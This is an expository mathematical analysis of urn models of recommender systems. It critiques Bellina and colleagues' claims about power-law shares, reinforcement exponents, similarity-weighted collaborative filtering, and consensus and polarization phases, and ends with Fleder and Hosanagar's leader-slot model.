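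This explains how two seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Bellina and colleagues derive a pure power law from a Pólya urn with many colours, while *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) reports that such an urn doesn't even produce "power-law-like behaviours". The first result describes the density of shares, and the second describes frequency by rank. Tria and colleagues start their urn with one ball of each colour, which usually means a much larger θ, but their conclusion also holds at θ = 1. They also show that the Hoppe urn fails in the same way, and that an urn can produce Zipf's law if drawing a colour for the first time adds further new colours to the urn.

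The Poisson–Dirichlet shares also arise in the Dirichlet process, a standard statistical tool for sorting data into an unknown number of groups. Statisticians don't count this process among the power laws either. *Beta processes, stick-breaking, and power laws* (2011) finds that it follows neither Zipf's law nor Heaps' law, under which the number of different items grows as a power of the length of the sequence. *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes its sorted weights as having exponential tails.

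The comparison with a Pareto distribution leads to the same place. A Pareto distribution, often used for large incomes, is a power law that starts at some minimum and has no upper limit. If its density falls more slowly than $x^{-3}$, or exactly at that rate, its variance is infinite, and one enormous value can dominate the average of a large sample. Nothing like that can happen with shares. The average of $x^k$ under the pure power law is

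$$\frac{1}{1 + k(M-1)},$$

which is finite for every k. For k = 1 it gives the mean share 1/M, and for k = 2 it gives 1/(2M − 1), from which the effective number of about 2 follows again. The power law in shares is wide because of the vast number of tiny values, whereas a Pareto distribution is wide because of a few gigantic ones.

### How much of the catalogue the user explores

Bellina and colleagues say that at r0 = 1/(M − 1) an independent user's ratings reconcile personalized recommendations with "the exploration of the whole item space". Elsewhere they claim only that users explore more than one item, and they cite the broad distribution of shares as confirmation.

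The modest claim is barely true. Two clicks from the same user's history are on the same item about half the time, as they would be if the user chose at random between two items. Seven in ten users end up giving most of their clicks to one item.

The stronger claim fails for individual users. In a catalogue of 500, the expected number of different items a user has tried is about 7.4 after 1,000 clicks, 9.7 after 10,000 and 12 after 100,000. Tria and colleagues show that this number grows only logarithmically in a Hoppe urn. The probability that the next click goes to something new is about 1% after a hundred clicks and 0.1% after a thousand. The user would need about 10<sup>150</sup> clicks to try half the catalogue. A long history also leaves few items that the user has sampled and dropped. At θ = 1 in an unlimited catalogue, the expected number of items with exactly k clicks is 1/k whenever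 the user has made at least k clicks in total, so on average only one item has a single click.

A broad distribution of shares doesn't confirm exploration either. At θ = 0.1, the shares span just as many orders of magnitude, with almost the same slope, but the favourite gets 94% of the clicks. The breadth comes mostly from items that have almost no chance of ever being clicked.

The claim holds in one sense. Early clicks differ by chance between users, so a large group covers the catalogue even though no individual user does. Among 1,000 independent users with 1,000 clicks each, about 15 people try any given item, and the chance that nobody has tried it is negligible. The recommendations are also personalized, in that two users rarely share a favourite, but because the model doesn't include tastes, the recommendations can only fit each user's early luck.

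A larger initial weight would give individual users more variety, but the distribution of shares would no longer be a pure power law. The listener with an effective number of 25 artists in a catalogue of 500 has an r0 of about 0.05 and a θ of about 25, and would try around 86 artists in 1,000 plays. The density of shares would still have a slope near −1 for rarely played artists, but it would start to fall more steeply at about 4% of plays.

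## Reinforcement weaker or stronger than proportional

In a Pólya urn, an item with twice the rating is exactly twice as likely to get the next click. Real reinforcement could be weaker, for example if people tire of songs they have played a lot. It could also be stronger, for example if a site gives its top slot to whatever the user plays most. To allow for both, we can raise each rating to a power β, the popularity exponent, so that the next click lands on item i with probability

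$$\frac{r_i^{\beta}}{r_1^{\beta} + r_2^{\beta} + \dots + r_M^{\beta}}.$$

The Pólya urn is the case β = 1. At β = 0 the user ignores past clicks, and at β = 2 an item with twice the rating is four times as likely to be clicked next.

The exponent matters from the second click onwards. With 500 items and r0 = 1/499, the first click gives the chosen item 500 times the rating of any other. The second click therefore goes to the same item with probability $500^{\beta}/(500^{\beta} + 499)$.

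| β | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second click repeats the first | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.998 |

### Response functions

With two items, the odds that an item gets the next click are the ratio of its weight to the other item's weight, raised to the power β. If one item has 60% of the weight, this ratio is 1.5. At β = 2 its odds are 2.25 to 1, so it gets the next click with probability 69%. At β = 0.5 the probability is 55%.

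The power rule is a special case of an urn that Hill, Lane and Sudderth introduced in 1980. In their urn, the probability that the next ball is black can be any function π of the current share x of black balls. Franchini calls π the urn function, and it is also known as the response function. For two items under the power rule,

$$\pi(x) = \frac{x^{\beta}}{x^{\beta} + (1-x)^{\beta}}.$$

If the ratings sum to T, the next click changes the share x by (π(x) − x)/(T + 1) on average. The share therefore tends to rise where π(x) > x and fall where π(x) < x. When π is continuous, the share always converges to a point where π(x) = x, but not every such point is a possible outcome. If the share tends to rise just below the point and fall just above it, the point is stable, and Hill, Lane and Sudderth showed that the share has a positive chance of converging to it. If these tendencies are reversed,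 the point is unstable. Pemantle proved that the share then has no chance of converging to the point, because random clicks keep moving it off the point and the average change moves it further away.

When β is below 1, equal shares are stable and the extremes 0 and 1 are unstable, and the reverse is true when β is above 1. At β = 1, π(x) = x everywhere, so the share has no tendency to rise or fall and can settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

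Other response functions allow an unequal split to last without giving one item everything. In an example from Franchini's review, each customer looks at three random earlier purchases and follows the majority with probability p. Equal market shares become unstable when p exceeds 5/6, and at p = 0.9 the stable shares are about 15% and 85%. Unequal splits last over a range of p, but for each p in that range the long-run share can take only two values, whereas the Pólya urn spreads users over a continuous range.

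### The regimes for a fixed catalogue

For any number of items, the long-run behaviour under the power rule depends only on β.

| | β up to 1/2 | β between 1/2 and 1 | β = 1 | β above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final shares | all equal | all equal | random, all above zero | one item has everything |
| Item with the most clicks | keeps changing | eventually fixed | eventually fixed | eventually fixed |
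| Clicks on the other items | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited | finitely many |

*Generalizations of Polya's urn Problem* (Chung, Handjani and Jungreis, 2003) gives short proofs of the results in the first row. For β above 1, the proof starts with two items and runs the process alongside a Pólya urn, using the same random numbers for both. The larger item in the process then always has at least as many clicks as the larger item in the urn. Since the urn almost never ends in an exact tie, the larger item eventually stays, say, at least 1.5 times as large as the other. At β = 2 it then attracts clicks at odds of at least 2.25 to 1, so the ratio of the two items' clicks eventually gets close to 2.25 or higher. Repeating the argument raises the ratio to about 5.1, then 26, and so on without limit.

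This proves that the winner's share tends to 1, but the loser could still collect clicks forever at an ever slower rate. We need a different argument to rule that out. We can't use exchangeability, which led to the Beta distribution, because it fails when β is not 1.

### A race between clocks

Herman Rubin settled the question with the following argument. Each item has its own alarm clock, independent of the others. While the item has rating r, the time until its clock rings is exponentially distributed with rate $r^{\beta}$, so it averages $r^{-\beta}$. When the clock rings, the item gains a click and the clock restarts at the higher rate.

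The order of the rings reproduces the click rule exactly, thanks to two properties of exponential waiting times:

- Among several independent waits, the chance that a particular one ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here that is $r_i^{\beta}$ divided by the sum of all the $r_j^{\beta}$, which is the click probability.
- A clock that hasn't rung yet has the same distribution of remaining time as one that has just been set. After each ring, we can therefore treat all the clocks as starting afresh.

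Clock time isn't real time, and the user's clicks correspond only to the order of the rings. The advantage is that each item now grows independently of the others. The average time an item needs to collect infinitely many clicks is

$$\frac{1}{r_0^{\beta}} + \frac{1}{(r_0+1)^{\beta}} + \frac{1}{(r_0+2)^{\beta}} + \dots$$

This sum is finite when β is above 1, so every clock rings infinitely often in a finite time. Because these times vary continuously, a tie has probability zero, and one item finishes first. At that moment every other item has only finitely many clicks. The infinite sequence of clicks is already complete by then, so the winner receives all but finitely many of them. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, calls the other items' later rings "ghost events" because they correspond to no click.

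At β = 2, with 500 items and r0 = 1/499, an item's first click takes about 249,000 units of clock time on average, but all its later clicks together take only about 1.6. After one item gets its first click, it takes about 499 units on average for any other item to get one. About 99.7% of users therefore never click on anything except their first choice. At β = 1.1, the same calculation gives only 0.4%. One item still eventually receives all further clicks, but most users try several first.

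When β is 1 or less, the sum is infinite, so with probability 1 no item finishes in finite time and all of them keep gaining clicks forever. At β = 1, each rating grows like $e^t$ in clock time t, multiplied by a random factor that follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter r0. This factor persists, and dividing each item's factor by the sum of all the factors gives the Dirichlet shares again. Lin uses the same method to derive the distribution without an urn.

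When β is below 1, each rating grows roughly like $((1-\beta)t)^{1/(1-\beta)}$, without a lasting random factor. Early luck gives an item a fixed head start in clock time, which matters less and less as t increases, so all items end with equal shares. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) show this with the same method in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*.

### Ahead in count, level in share

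The clocks also explain why one item can stay ahead forever even as the shares become equal. The difference between the times at which two items reach rating n is a sum of independent random terms, one for each click. The term for the click at rating k has mean zero and variance $2k^{-2\beta}$. If β is above 1/2, these variances have a finite sum, so the difference settles at some fixed value D as n grows. One item then reaches every sufficiently high rating before the other.

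A head start of D units gives a lead of about $D n^{\beta}$ clicks when the ratings are near n, because they are then growing by about $n^{\beta}$ clicks per unit. The lead in clicks therefore increases without limit, but as a fraction of all clicks it shrinks like $n^{\beta-1}$. At β = 3/4, a 100-fold increase in clicks multiplies the lead by about 32 and cuts the leader's advantage in share to about a third of its earlier value. *Finite & Infinite Polya Processes* (Joyandeh, 2019) simulates four items at β = 3/5 up to 600,000 clicks, and the leading item stays ahead while its share falls back towards a quarter.

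When β is 1/2 or less, the variances sum to infinity, so the time difference keeps changing sign and the lead changes infinitely often. *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* (Oliveira and Spencer, 2018) credits the full set of regimes for the power rule to Khanin and Khanin, who were modelling how one of a nerve cell's outgrowths becomes its axon.

The same criteria hold when a general function f(n) replaces $n^{\beta}$. One item takes all but finitely many clicks exactly when the sum of 1/f(n) is finite, and a permanent leader emerges exactly when the sum of 1/f(n)² is finite. The result on leaders previously required f to stay above some positive minimum, but *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (Iyer, 2024) removes this requirement.

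### How fast a deviation grows or shrinks

These results describe infinitely long histories. To see what happens sooner, we can follow a small deviation from equal shares. Write item i's share as $1/M + \epsilon_i$. Since the shares sum to 1, the deviations sum to zero. When they are small compared with 1/M,

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}+\epsilon_i\right)^{\beta} \approx M^{-\beta}(1+\beta M\epsilon_i).$$

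Adding this over all items gives about $M^{1-\beta}$, because the deviations cancel. The probability that the next click lands on item i is therefore about $1/M + \beta\epsilon_i$. On average a click moves the share towards this probability by a fraction 1/(t + M r0) of the gap, so

$$\frac{d\epsilon_i}{dt} \approx \frac{(\beta-1)\,\epsilon_i}{t+Mr_0}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \epsilon_i \propto (t+Mr_0)^{\beta-1}.$$

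Bellina and colleagues do the same calculation but leave out the factor 1/(t + M r0) in the last step and say that deviations vanish exponentially when β is below 1. With the factor included, the deviations shrink only as a power of the number of clicks, because each click changes an item's share less than the previous click did.

A deviation halves when the number of clicks grows by a factor of $2^{1/(1-\beta)}$, which is 4 at β = 0.5, about 1,000 at β = 0.9, and about 10<sup>30</sup> at β = 0.99.

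The calculation also explains the threshold at β = 1/2. After n clicks, the random variation from recent clicks is of order $n^{-1/2}$. Early deviations shrink more slowly than this if β is above 1/2, so they remain detectable, but they shrink faster and become undetectable if β is below 1/2.

A small initial weight makes the calculation unreliable at the start of a user's history. With r0 = 1/499, the first click takes one item from 0.2% to about 50%, which is far from a small deviation. The clocks still work here. An item the user hasn't tried rings at rate $r_0^{\beta}$, so half the catalogue has rung after about $0.69/r_0^{\beta}$ units of clock time. Estimating how far the earlier items have grown by then gives the number of clicks a user needs to try half of 500 items:

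| β | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks needed, roughly | 8,000 | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>150</sup> |

At β = 0.9 equal shares are the certain outcome in theory, but no listener will live to see them.

### Is β = 1 a knife edge?

The Beta distribution and the power law it contains depend on β being exactly 1. Any other value eventually leads either to equal shares or to one item taking nearly every choice. Reinforcement on a real site combines the effects of software, habit and boredom, so a critic can fairly ask why its exponent should be 1 rather than 0.93 or 1.08.

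One explanation for proportional reinforcement is that the designers chose it. Bellina and colleagues point out that the standard formula for user–user collaborative filtering uses ratings to the first power, which corresponds to β = 1. That is true of the scores, but the exponent in the formula doesn't determine the exponent in behaviour, because a click also depends on what the site does with the scores and how the user responds. If the site shows only the ten highest-scoring items, the eleventh gets no clicks from the list, however close its score is to the tenth.

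The rule only has to be proportional for large ratings. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that the final shares still follow a Dirichlet distribution if f(n)/n approaches any positive constant. Adding a fixed amount to every rating, for example, only changes the initial weight. But if f(n) = n log n, which grows only slightly faster than n, one item's share tends to 1, though the others continue to receive clicks forever.

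A better reply is that real histories are too short for shares to reach their limits when β is near 1. At β = 0.9, halving a deviation takes about 1,000 times as many clicks, so someone with a few thousand clicks is still far from equal shares. For two items and β above 1, Oliveira proves that the chance of the loser still having at least some fixed fraction of the clicks, say 10%, falls only as $n^{1-\beta}$, so at β = 1.1 halving this chance also takes about 1,000 times as many clicks. Over any realistic history, then, exponents near 1 produce shares that are unequal but not concentrated on a single item.

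The larger the catalogue, the closer the exponent must be to 1 to behave like proportional reinforcement. With r0 = 1/(M − 1), the untried items together have a weight of $(M-1)^{1-\beta}$ after the first click, compared with about 1 for the chosen item. In a catalogue of 500,000 items, the chance that the second click repeats the first is 0.21 at β = 0.9 and 0.79 at β = 1.1. With 500 items, the chances are 0.35 and 0.65. The range of exponents that behave similarly therefore narrows as the catalogue grows, although the critical value stays at 1. Bellina and colleagues argue that the critical behaviour is stable because this value doesn't change when new items arrive. To keep the first click's effect steady at another exponent as the catalogue grows, r0 would have to fall in proportion to $M^{-1/\beta}$ instead of 1/M.

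### What the reply costs

If every exponent near 1 gives broad shares, broad shares can't show that β equals 1. Bellina and colleagues set β = 1 when they compare their model with data from the music site last.fm, because the ratings there are broadly distributed. Since they used the breadth of the ratings to choose the exponent, reproducing that breadth is only weak evidence for the model.

The exponent is also hard to estimate separately from the initial weight. By a rough calculation, a user with β = 0.9 and r0 = 1/499 tries between 15 and 20 of 500 items in 1,000 clicks, compared with 7.4 at β = 1. A researcher who assumed β = 1 could match the larger number by making the initial weight about three times as large. The two models would produce similar records over those 1,000 clicks, although they predict different behavior afterward.

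When β differs from 1, the spread of shares also depends on how long the user has been clicking, and no formula as simple as the Beta distribution describes it. This dependence on time offers a way to test the exponent. Suppose many users have given one of two items 60% of their first 100 clicks. At β = 1, and with a negligible initial weight, that item's average share should still be 60% after 10,000 clicks. At β = 0.9, it should have fallen to about 56%. An individual user's share typically moves by about five percentage points over this period by chance alone, so the difference would show up only in an average over many users. Franchini describes how to recover the whole response function from the path of a changing share, but a share that has stopped moving shows only that π(x) = x at that value of x.

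The test assumes that the items are equally appealing. The Pólya urn model also requires this, in addition to β = 1. Gottfried and Grosskinsky multiply each item's weight by a fixed number that represents its appeal. At β = 1, the most appealing item's share then tends to 1, even if its advantage is tiny and its start is unlucky. Below β = 1, the final shares are proportional to appeal raised to the power 1/(1 − β), so the item the user liked best from the start gets the largest share, whatever they clicked on first. At β = 0.9 this power is 10, so an item with 10% more appeal ends up with about 2.6 times the share, and one with twice the appeal with about 1,000 times the share. Weak reinforcement can thus turn modest differences in taste into permanent shares that span several orders of magnitude, without any fine-tuning of β.

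## Many users: from personal shares to item popularity

So far each user has had a private urn. Under collaborative filtering, other people's clicks also affect what a user is likely to choose. Bellina and colleagues model this by adding a second exponent, the similarity exponent α, which sets how strongly a user's recommendations depend on people with similar histories.

### The click rule

There are N users and M items, and every user starts with a rating of r0 for every item. At each step, the model picks one user at random. If it picks user u, the click lands on item i with probability

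$$P_u(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{N}\frac{s_{uv}^{\alpha}}{\sum_{w}s_{uw}^{\alpha}}\cdot\frac{r_{vi}^{\beta}}{\sum_{j}r_{vj}^{\beta}}.$$

The first fraction is the weight that u's recommendations give to user v, based on their similarity $s_{uv}$. The second is the single-user power rule applied to v's ratings. The full rule is therefore equivalent to picking a user v, with more similar users more likely to be picked, and then clicking as v would. The sum includes u, so users can also copy themselves.

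The model measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two users' lists of ratings:

$$s_{uv}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{r_{ui}}{L_u}\cdot\frac{r_{vi}}{L_v},\qquad L_u=\sqrt{r_{u1}^2+\dots+r_{uM}^2}.$$

The similarity equals 1 when two users have the same shares, however many clicks each has made, and is close to 0 when they have clicked on different items.

Take the three invented users from the first section. Ana's ratings are 17, 1, 1 and 1, Ben's are 1, 15, 3 and 1, and Chloe's are 1, 3, 15 and 1. Ben's similarity is 0.39 to Chloe and 0.14 to Ana. With β = 1, Ben's next click has these probabilities:

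| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| α = 2 | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| α = ∞ | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

At α = 0 everyone counts equally, so Ben, Ana and Chloe all have the same click probabilities. As α rises, Ana's influence on Ben disappears before Chloe's. At α = ∞ Ben's click probabilities equal his own shares.

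This limit holds for any number of users. A similarity below 1 goes to zero when raised to ever higher powers, so only users with a similarity of exactly 1 keep any weight. Those users have the same shares as u, so copying them is the same as copying u. At α = ∞ and β = 1, the model is therefore exactly N separate Pólya urns.

### Disorder, consensus and polarization

When β is not 1, the model has three long-run outcomes, which Bellina and colleagues call phases:

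- Disorder, for β below 1: every user clicks on all items equally often.
- Consensus, for β above 1 and α below 1: all users end up on the same item.
- Polarization, for β above 1 and α above 1: each user ends up on one item, but different users have different ones.

In their simulations with 40 users, 40 items and β = 5, all users settle on one item when α = 0.5 but split into groups when α = 5.

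With two users and two items, the state of the system is a point in a square whose coordinates are the two users' shares for item 1. The centre represents disorder, the two corners where the users agree represent consensus, and the two where they disagree represent polarization. For β below 1, the state moves on average towards the centre from everywhere in the square. At β = 1.5 and α = 0.5, it moves on average towards the consensus corners. At α = 1.5, the polarization corners also attract nearby points, and as α goes to infinity, the regions attracted to the four corners approach equal quarters of the square.

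The boundary is at β = 1, as it was for a single user, and doesn't depend on α. When each user's shares are nearly equal, the similarities between users differ from 1 only by terms of the order of the squared deviations from equal shares. Each user therefore roughly copies the average user, whose deviations shrink when β is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

"Polarization" is a strong word for the third phase. The items have no political or other content, and at α = ∞ the users don't influence one another at all; each just gets stuck on an early favourite. The 2025 review *Opinion dynamics* summarizes this model as showing that more similarity bias promotes polarization. It also warns that it is difficult to draw general conclusions about personalization, because the outcome depends on the algorithm and on how people change their opinions.

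### Why the similarity boundary is at 1

Suppose β is so large that users always recommend their favourite. Half of the users favour item A and half favour item B, and each user has a small share ε for the other group's favourite. The similarity between members of different groups is then about 2ε. A user's next click goes to the other group's favourite with probability about $(2\epsilon)^{\alpha}$, and ε shrinks only if this probability is smaller than ε.

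With ε = 1%, the probability is 14% at α = 0.5, 2% at α = 1 and 0.04% at α = 2. The groups therefore merge in the first two cases and move further apart in the last. For α of 1 or less, $(2\epsilon)^{\alpha}$ exceeds ε however small ε is, so two groups can't last. For α above 1 they can, provided that

$$\epsilon < 2^{-\alpha/(\alpha-1)}.$$

At α = 2 this limit is about 25%. At α = 1.1 it is 0.05%, so the groups survive only if their members are already almost completely devoted to one item. Minorities are more fragile than equal halves because more people outside the group influence each member.

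Consensus is stable at any α, since users who all favour the same item recommend it to each other. Above α = 1 the model can therefore end in either consensus or polarization, depending on early luck. At α = ∞ and β above 1, each user independently settles on one of the M items, all equally likely. The other N − 1 users all match the first with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{M}\right)^{N-1}=M^{1-N}.$$

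For $N$ users and $M$ items, the formula $M^{1-N}$ gives a chance of consensus of one half with two users and two items, and four in a million with three users and 500 items. Bellina and colleagues compared the formula with 1,000 simulated runs per setting. For large enough $M$, the chance of consensus fell with the number of users as predicted, but for small $M$ there were large discrepancies. With the number of users fixed, the chance also fell with $M$ at the predicted rate, although it was much higher than $M^{1-N}$.

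The boundary at α = 1 is sharp only in large systems, and its position depends on the number of items. According to the caption of their phase diagram, the line is exact when N is infinite, but in their simulations, adding users makes the transition more abrupt without moving it to α = 1. Adding items makes the transition more abrupt and also moves it to α = 1.

Their appendix can't explain this because it contains an algebra error. If two users with different favourites each spread a share ε evenly over the other M − 1 items, their similarity is about 2ε/(M − 1). The appendix gives about 2(M − 1)ε, which is about 10 for 500 items and ε = 1%, although a cosine can't exceed 1. Both expressions are proportional to ε, so the boundary stays at α = 1. But under the correct one, a larger catalogue makes users with different favourites *less* similar, which helps separate groups survive.

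In *Interacting non-linear reinforced stochastic processes*, Crimaldi, Louis and Minelli (2020) prove a related result for links of fixed strength. In their model, an agent's probability of making a choice combines the average inclination of all agents with a response to the agent's own inclination. If the response is nonlinear, a strong link makes all agents agree, but a weak one can leave two groups with permanently different inclinations. This transition from division to agreement doesn't require a large population. If the response is linear, which corresponds to β = 1, any link between all the agents eventually makes them agree.

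### Independent users make popularity flat

We now return to β = 1 and start with independent users at r0 = 1/(M − 1), whose shares follow the power law exactly. When we add up their ratings to get each item's popularity, the effects of chance in their early choices partly cancel out, by an amount we can calculate.

For one user and 500 items, the standard deviation of an item's share is about 16 times its mean. Adding up N independent users multiplies the mean by N but the standard deviation only by √N. The ratio of the two is therefore

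$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}=\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{N(Mr_0+1)}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{M}{2N}}.$$

With 1,000 users, the ratio is 0.50. The most popular of the 500 items typically has about three times the average popularity, and only about three items have less than a tenth of the average. With a million users, the ratio is 0.016, so nearly all items are within a few percent of each other in popularity. Users still give an average of 62% of their clicks to a single favourite item.

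The flatness depends on the number of users per item. If there are as many users as items, the standard deviation of popularity is still 71% of the mean, and if items greatly outnumber users, popularity is very uneven just because most items are nobody's favourite. But when users greatly outnumber items, chance differences between individual users average out. A broad distribution of popularity then requires something users have in common, such as shared tastes or a link between their choices.

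### One urn for everybody

The strongest link would be a site that recommends items in proportion to their total clicks. The pooled rating of an item starts at N r0 and rises by one whenever anyone clicks on it. This is again a Pólya urn, with N r0 in place of r0, so an item's share of all clicks follows

$$\text{Beta}\big(N r_0,\ (M-1)N r_0\big).$$

The Beta distribution is a pure power law when its second parameter is 1, which now requires

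$$r_0=\frac{1}{N(M-1)}.$$

With 1,000 users and 500 items, this is 1/499,000, compared with 1/499 for independent users. All the users together now have the same total initial weight that each independent user had.

Popularity is then as uneven as one user's shares were. The standard deviation is about 16 times the mean, and the top item gets 62% of all clicks on average. Once the pooled shares have settled, each user's clicks are random draws from the same probabilities, so all users end up with the same favourite and the same shares for everything else. A plot of one user's shares would look much like the plot for an independent user, but here a second user's plot would have the same items in the same order.

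Bellina and colleagues use this Beta distribution as an approximation for α = 0. They divide every rating by N in their derivation and state that the reinforcement is then S = 1/N. But this also divides the initial weight by N, and since only the ratio r0/S matters, the parameter would still be r0. The factor of N comes from adding up the users' clicks.

### Averaging shares is different from pooling clicks

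The approximation's bigger problem is that it fails at the initial weight that is supposed to produce the power law. At α = 0 the click rule averages the users' *shares*, and a user who hasn't clicked yet counts as much as any other.

With 1,000 users, 500 items and r0 = 1/499,000, the first click in a pooled urn gives the chosen item about half of the total weight. The next click, whoever makes it, then has about a 50% chance of repeating the first. Under the averaging rule, the first click puts nearly all of one user's weight on the chosen item, but the other 999 users still have equal weight on every item. The chosen item's average share is about 0.3%, which is the probability that the next click repeats the first. By the time most users have clicked once, their clicks are spread over much of the catalogue, and no single item can easily dominate.

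Dai Pra, Louis and Minelli (2014), in *Synchronization via interacting reinforcement*, studied linked urns of this kind, and their calculation shows how uneven popularity can get. In their version, every user clicks once per round. A user's kth click changes that user's share for an item by at most 1/(k + M r0), and the average over all users by 1/N of that. Adding up the variance from all clicks gives

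$$\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{M-1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{(k+Mr_0)^2}}.$$

The sum is largest, at about 1.64, when r0 is close to zero. For 1,000 users and 500 items, the ratio therefore can't exceed about 0.91, whereas the pooled urn predicts about 16. For a million users, it can't exceed about 0.03. Picking users at random, as Bellina and colleagues do, gives early clicks more influence, but by a rough calculation it raises the 0.91 limit only to about 1.1.

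The table compares the cases for 1,000 users and 500 items. As before, the effective number of items is based on the chance that two clicks by the same user are on the same item. The α = 0 rows assume one click per user per round.

| | Effective number of items per user | Popularity: standard deviation ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent users, r0 = 1/499 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| Independent users, r0 = 1/499,000 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
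| Pooled clicks, r0 = 1/499 | 334 | 0.71 |
| Pooled clicks, r0 = 1/499,000 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| Averaged shares (α = 0), r0 = 1/499 | 378 | 0.57 |
| Averaged shares (α = 0), r0 = 1/499,000 | 275 | 0.91 |

No single initial weight gives a power law for both independent users and a pooled urn. With the larger weight, the pooled urn spreads each user's clicks over hundreds of items, while with the smaller one, over 99% of independent users give more than 90% of their clicks to one item.

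The conclusion is stronger for the click rule that Bellina and colleagues use. When users greatly outnumber items, no initial weight r0 gives a power law at α = 0, because the average shares stay close to equal for any r0. The pooled formula is accurate when M r0 is much larger than 1, but popularity is then nearly equal across items.

### Between the extremes

For intermediate values of α there is no exact formula, so Bellina and colleagues simulated 1,000 users and 500 items at β = 1. With r0 = 1/499, the shares follow a line of slope −1 at α = 10 and α = 100, as they would for independent users, but not at α = 2. Popularity becomes more uneven as α falls because users' choices become correlated.

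With r0 = 1/499,000, the text reports that the shares at α = 0 deviate from the predicted power law, but the caption describes them as close to a power law. The calculation above suggests that the text is right. It also agrees with the finding that popularity at α = 0 is more uneven than for independent urns. As α rises, popularity gets closer to the independent case.

The shares follow the power law better at α = 2 and α = 3 than at α = 0, even though the formula was meant for α = 0. This is probably because any small total initial weight produces a slope of −1 among rarely clicked items. At the higher values of α, a peak also appears near a share of 1, as we would expect from nearly independent users with a tiny initial weight.

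Bellina and colleagues conclude that one of the two limits describes the behaviour well at any α. This seems to overstate the fit, since the shares at α = 2 don't fit the independent limit when r0 = 1/499, and the simulation at α = 0 doesn't fit the limit predicted for it.

A rough calculation shows why α = 2 and α = 10 differ. With r0 = 1/499, two users who have each made one click, on different items, have a similarity of about 0.006. In a population of 1,000, the total weight of all such users in a user's recommendations, relative to the user's own history, is about 6 at α = 1, 0.04 at α = 2 and practically zero at α = 10. Users who clicked on the same item first start with a similarity of 1 at any α, but if one then clicks on that item again and the other tries a new one, their similarity falls to about 0.7. Each then has a weight of about 0.5 in the other's recommendations at α = 2,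 but only 0.03 at α = 10.

The weight of strangers also grows with the size of the site. With a million users, it is about 6,000 times the weight of a user's own history at α = 1 and about 36 times at α = 2. Bellina and colleagues argue that their critical regime is stable when new users join. The boundary at β = 1 is stable, but the same α can describe nearly independent users on a small site and heavily linked users on a large one.

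This matters for the paper's claim that standard collaborative filtering, with α = β = 1, is in the "optimal region" between random and overly narrow recommendations. The value β = 1 puts it on the boundary, but whether users get different recommendations there depends on how much they influence each other. The paper plots no share distributions for α = 1, and the weights above suggest that other people's clicks would count for far more than a user's own, at least early on.

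Users who look independent may still converge eventually. *Fluctuation Theorems for Synchronization of Interacting Pólya's urns* (Crimaldi, Dai Pra and Minelli, 2014) studies urns in which each click follows the average share with a fixed probability p and the urn's own share otherwise. For any p above zero, all the urns converge to the same random share. If p is below 1/2, the gap between an urn and the average shrinks only as $t^{-p}$ after t clicks, so with p = 0.01, halving it takes about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many clicks. The theorem doesn't cover links that weaken as users grow apart. But ratings in the model of Bellina and colleagues never fall to zero, so at any finite α every user keeps some influence on every other. The independence seen at α = 10 could therefore be a very long transient.

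## Recommenders that favour the leader, and users with tastes of their own

In a Pólya urn, an item that is slightly ahead has a slightly better chance of getting the next click. But a site with a "most played" slot gives the whole slot to the leader, however narrow its lead. Users also have their own tastes, such as a preference for jazz, before they click on anything. Both the slot and these tastes change the response function, and therefore the predicted spread of shares.

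### One slot for the leader

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) models a group of similar customers who buy one of two products, white or black, at each step. A taste urn with a fixed fraction p of white balls represents what customers would buy on their own. A sales urn starts with one ball of each colour and gains a ball of the matching colour with each purchase. The recommender shows whichever product has more balls in the sales urn, or picks at random if they are tied. The customer accepts the recommendation with probability r (unrelated to the initial weight r0) and otherwise buys according to taste.

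If white's share of sales is x, the next purchase is white with probability

$$\pi(x)=\begin{cases} p(1-r) & \text{if } x<1/2,\\ p(1-r)+r/2 & \text{if } x=1/2,\\ p(1-r)+r & \text{if } x>1/2.\end{cases}$$

As long as black leads, every purchase is white with the same probability, p(1 − r), whatever the size of the lead. If black leads forever, white's share therefore converges to p(1 − r), which is only possible if that number is below 1/2. If white leads forever, its share converges to p(1 − r) + r, which has to be above 1/2. Both outcomes are possible when

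$$p(1-r)<\tfrac12<p(1-r)+r.$$

For p = 0.7, this means that customers must accept more than about 29% of recommendations. Below that, white always wins in the end.

With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, white's share converges to either 0.35 or 0.85. If the two colours start tied, white takes the lead with probability 0.6. Once it is one ball ahead, it ever falls back to a tie with probability 0.15/0.85, by a standard result on random walks, so it keeps the lead forever with probability 0.82. Black takes the lead with probability 0.4 and keeps it forever with probability 1 − 0.35/0.65 = 0.46. From a tie, white therefore goes ahead for good with probability 0.49 and black with probability 0.18. Otherwise they tie again and the process repeats, so white's share converges to 0.35 with probability 0.18/(0.49 + 0.18), or about 0.27, and to 0.85 with probability 0.73.

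White's average final share is 71%, close to its 70% share of taste, although no group of customers ends up near 71%. In about two thirds of runs, the first purchase decides the leader permanently. A head start of ten balls would raise black's chance of winning from 27% to over 99%, but wouldn't change the two possible shares.

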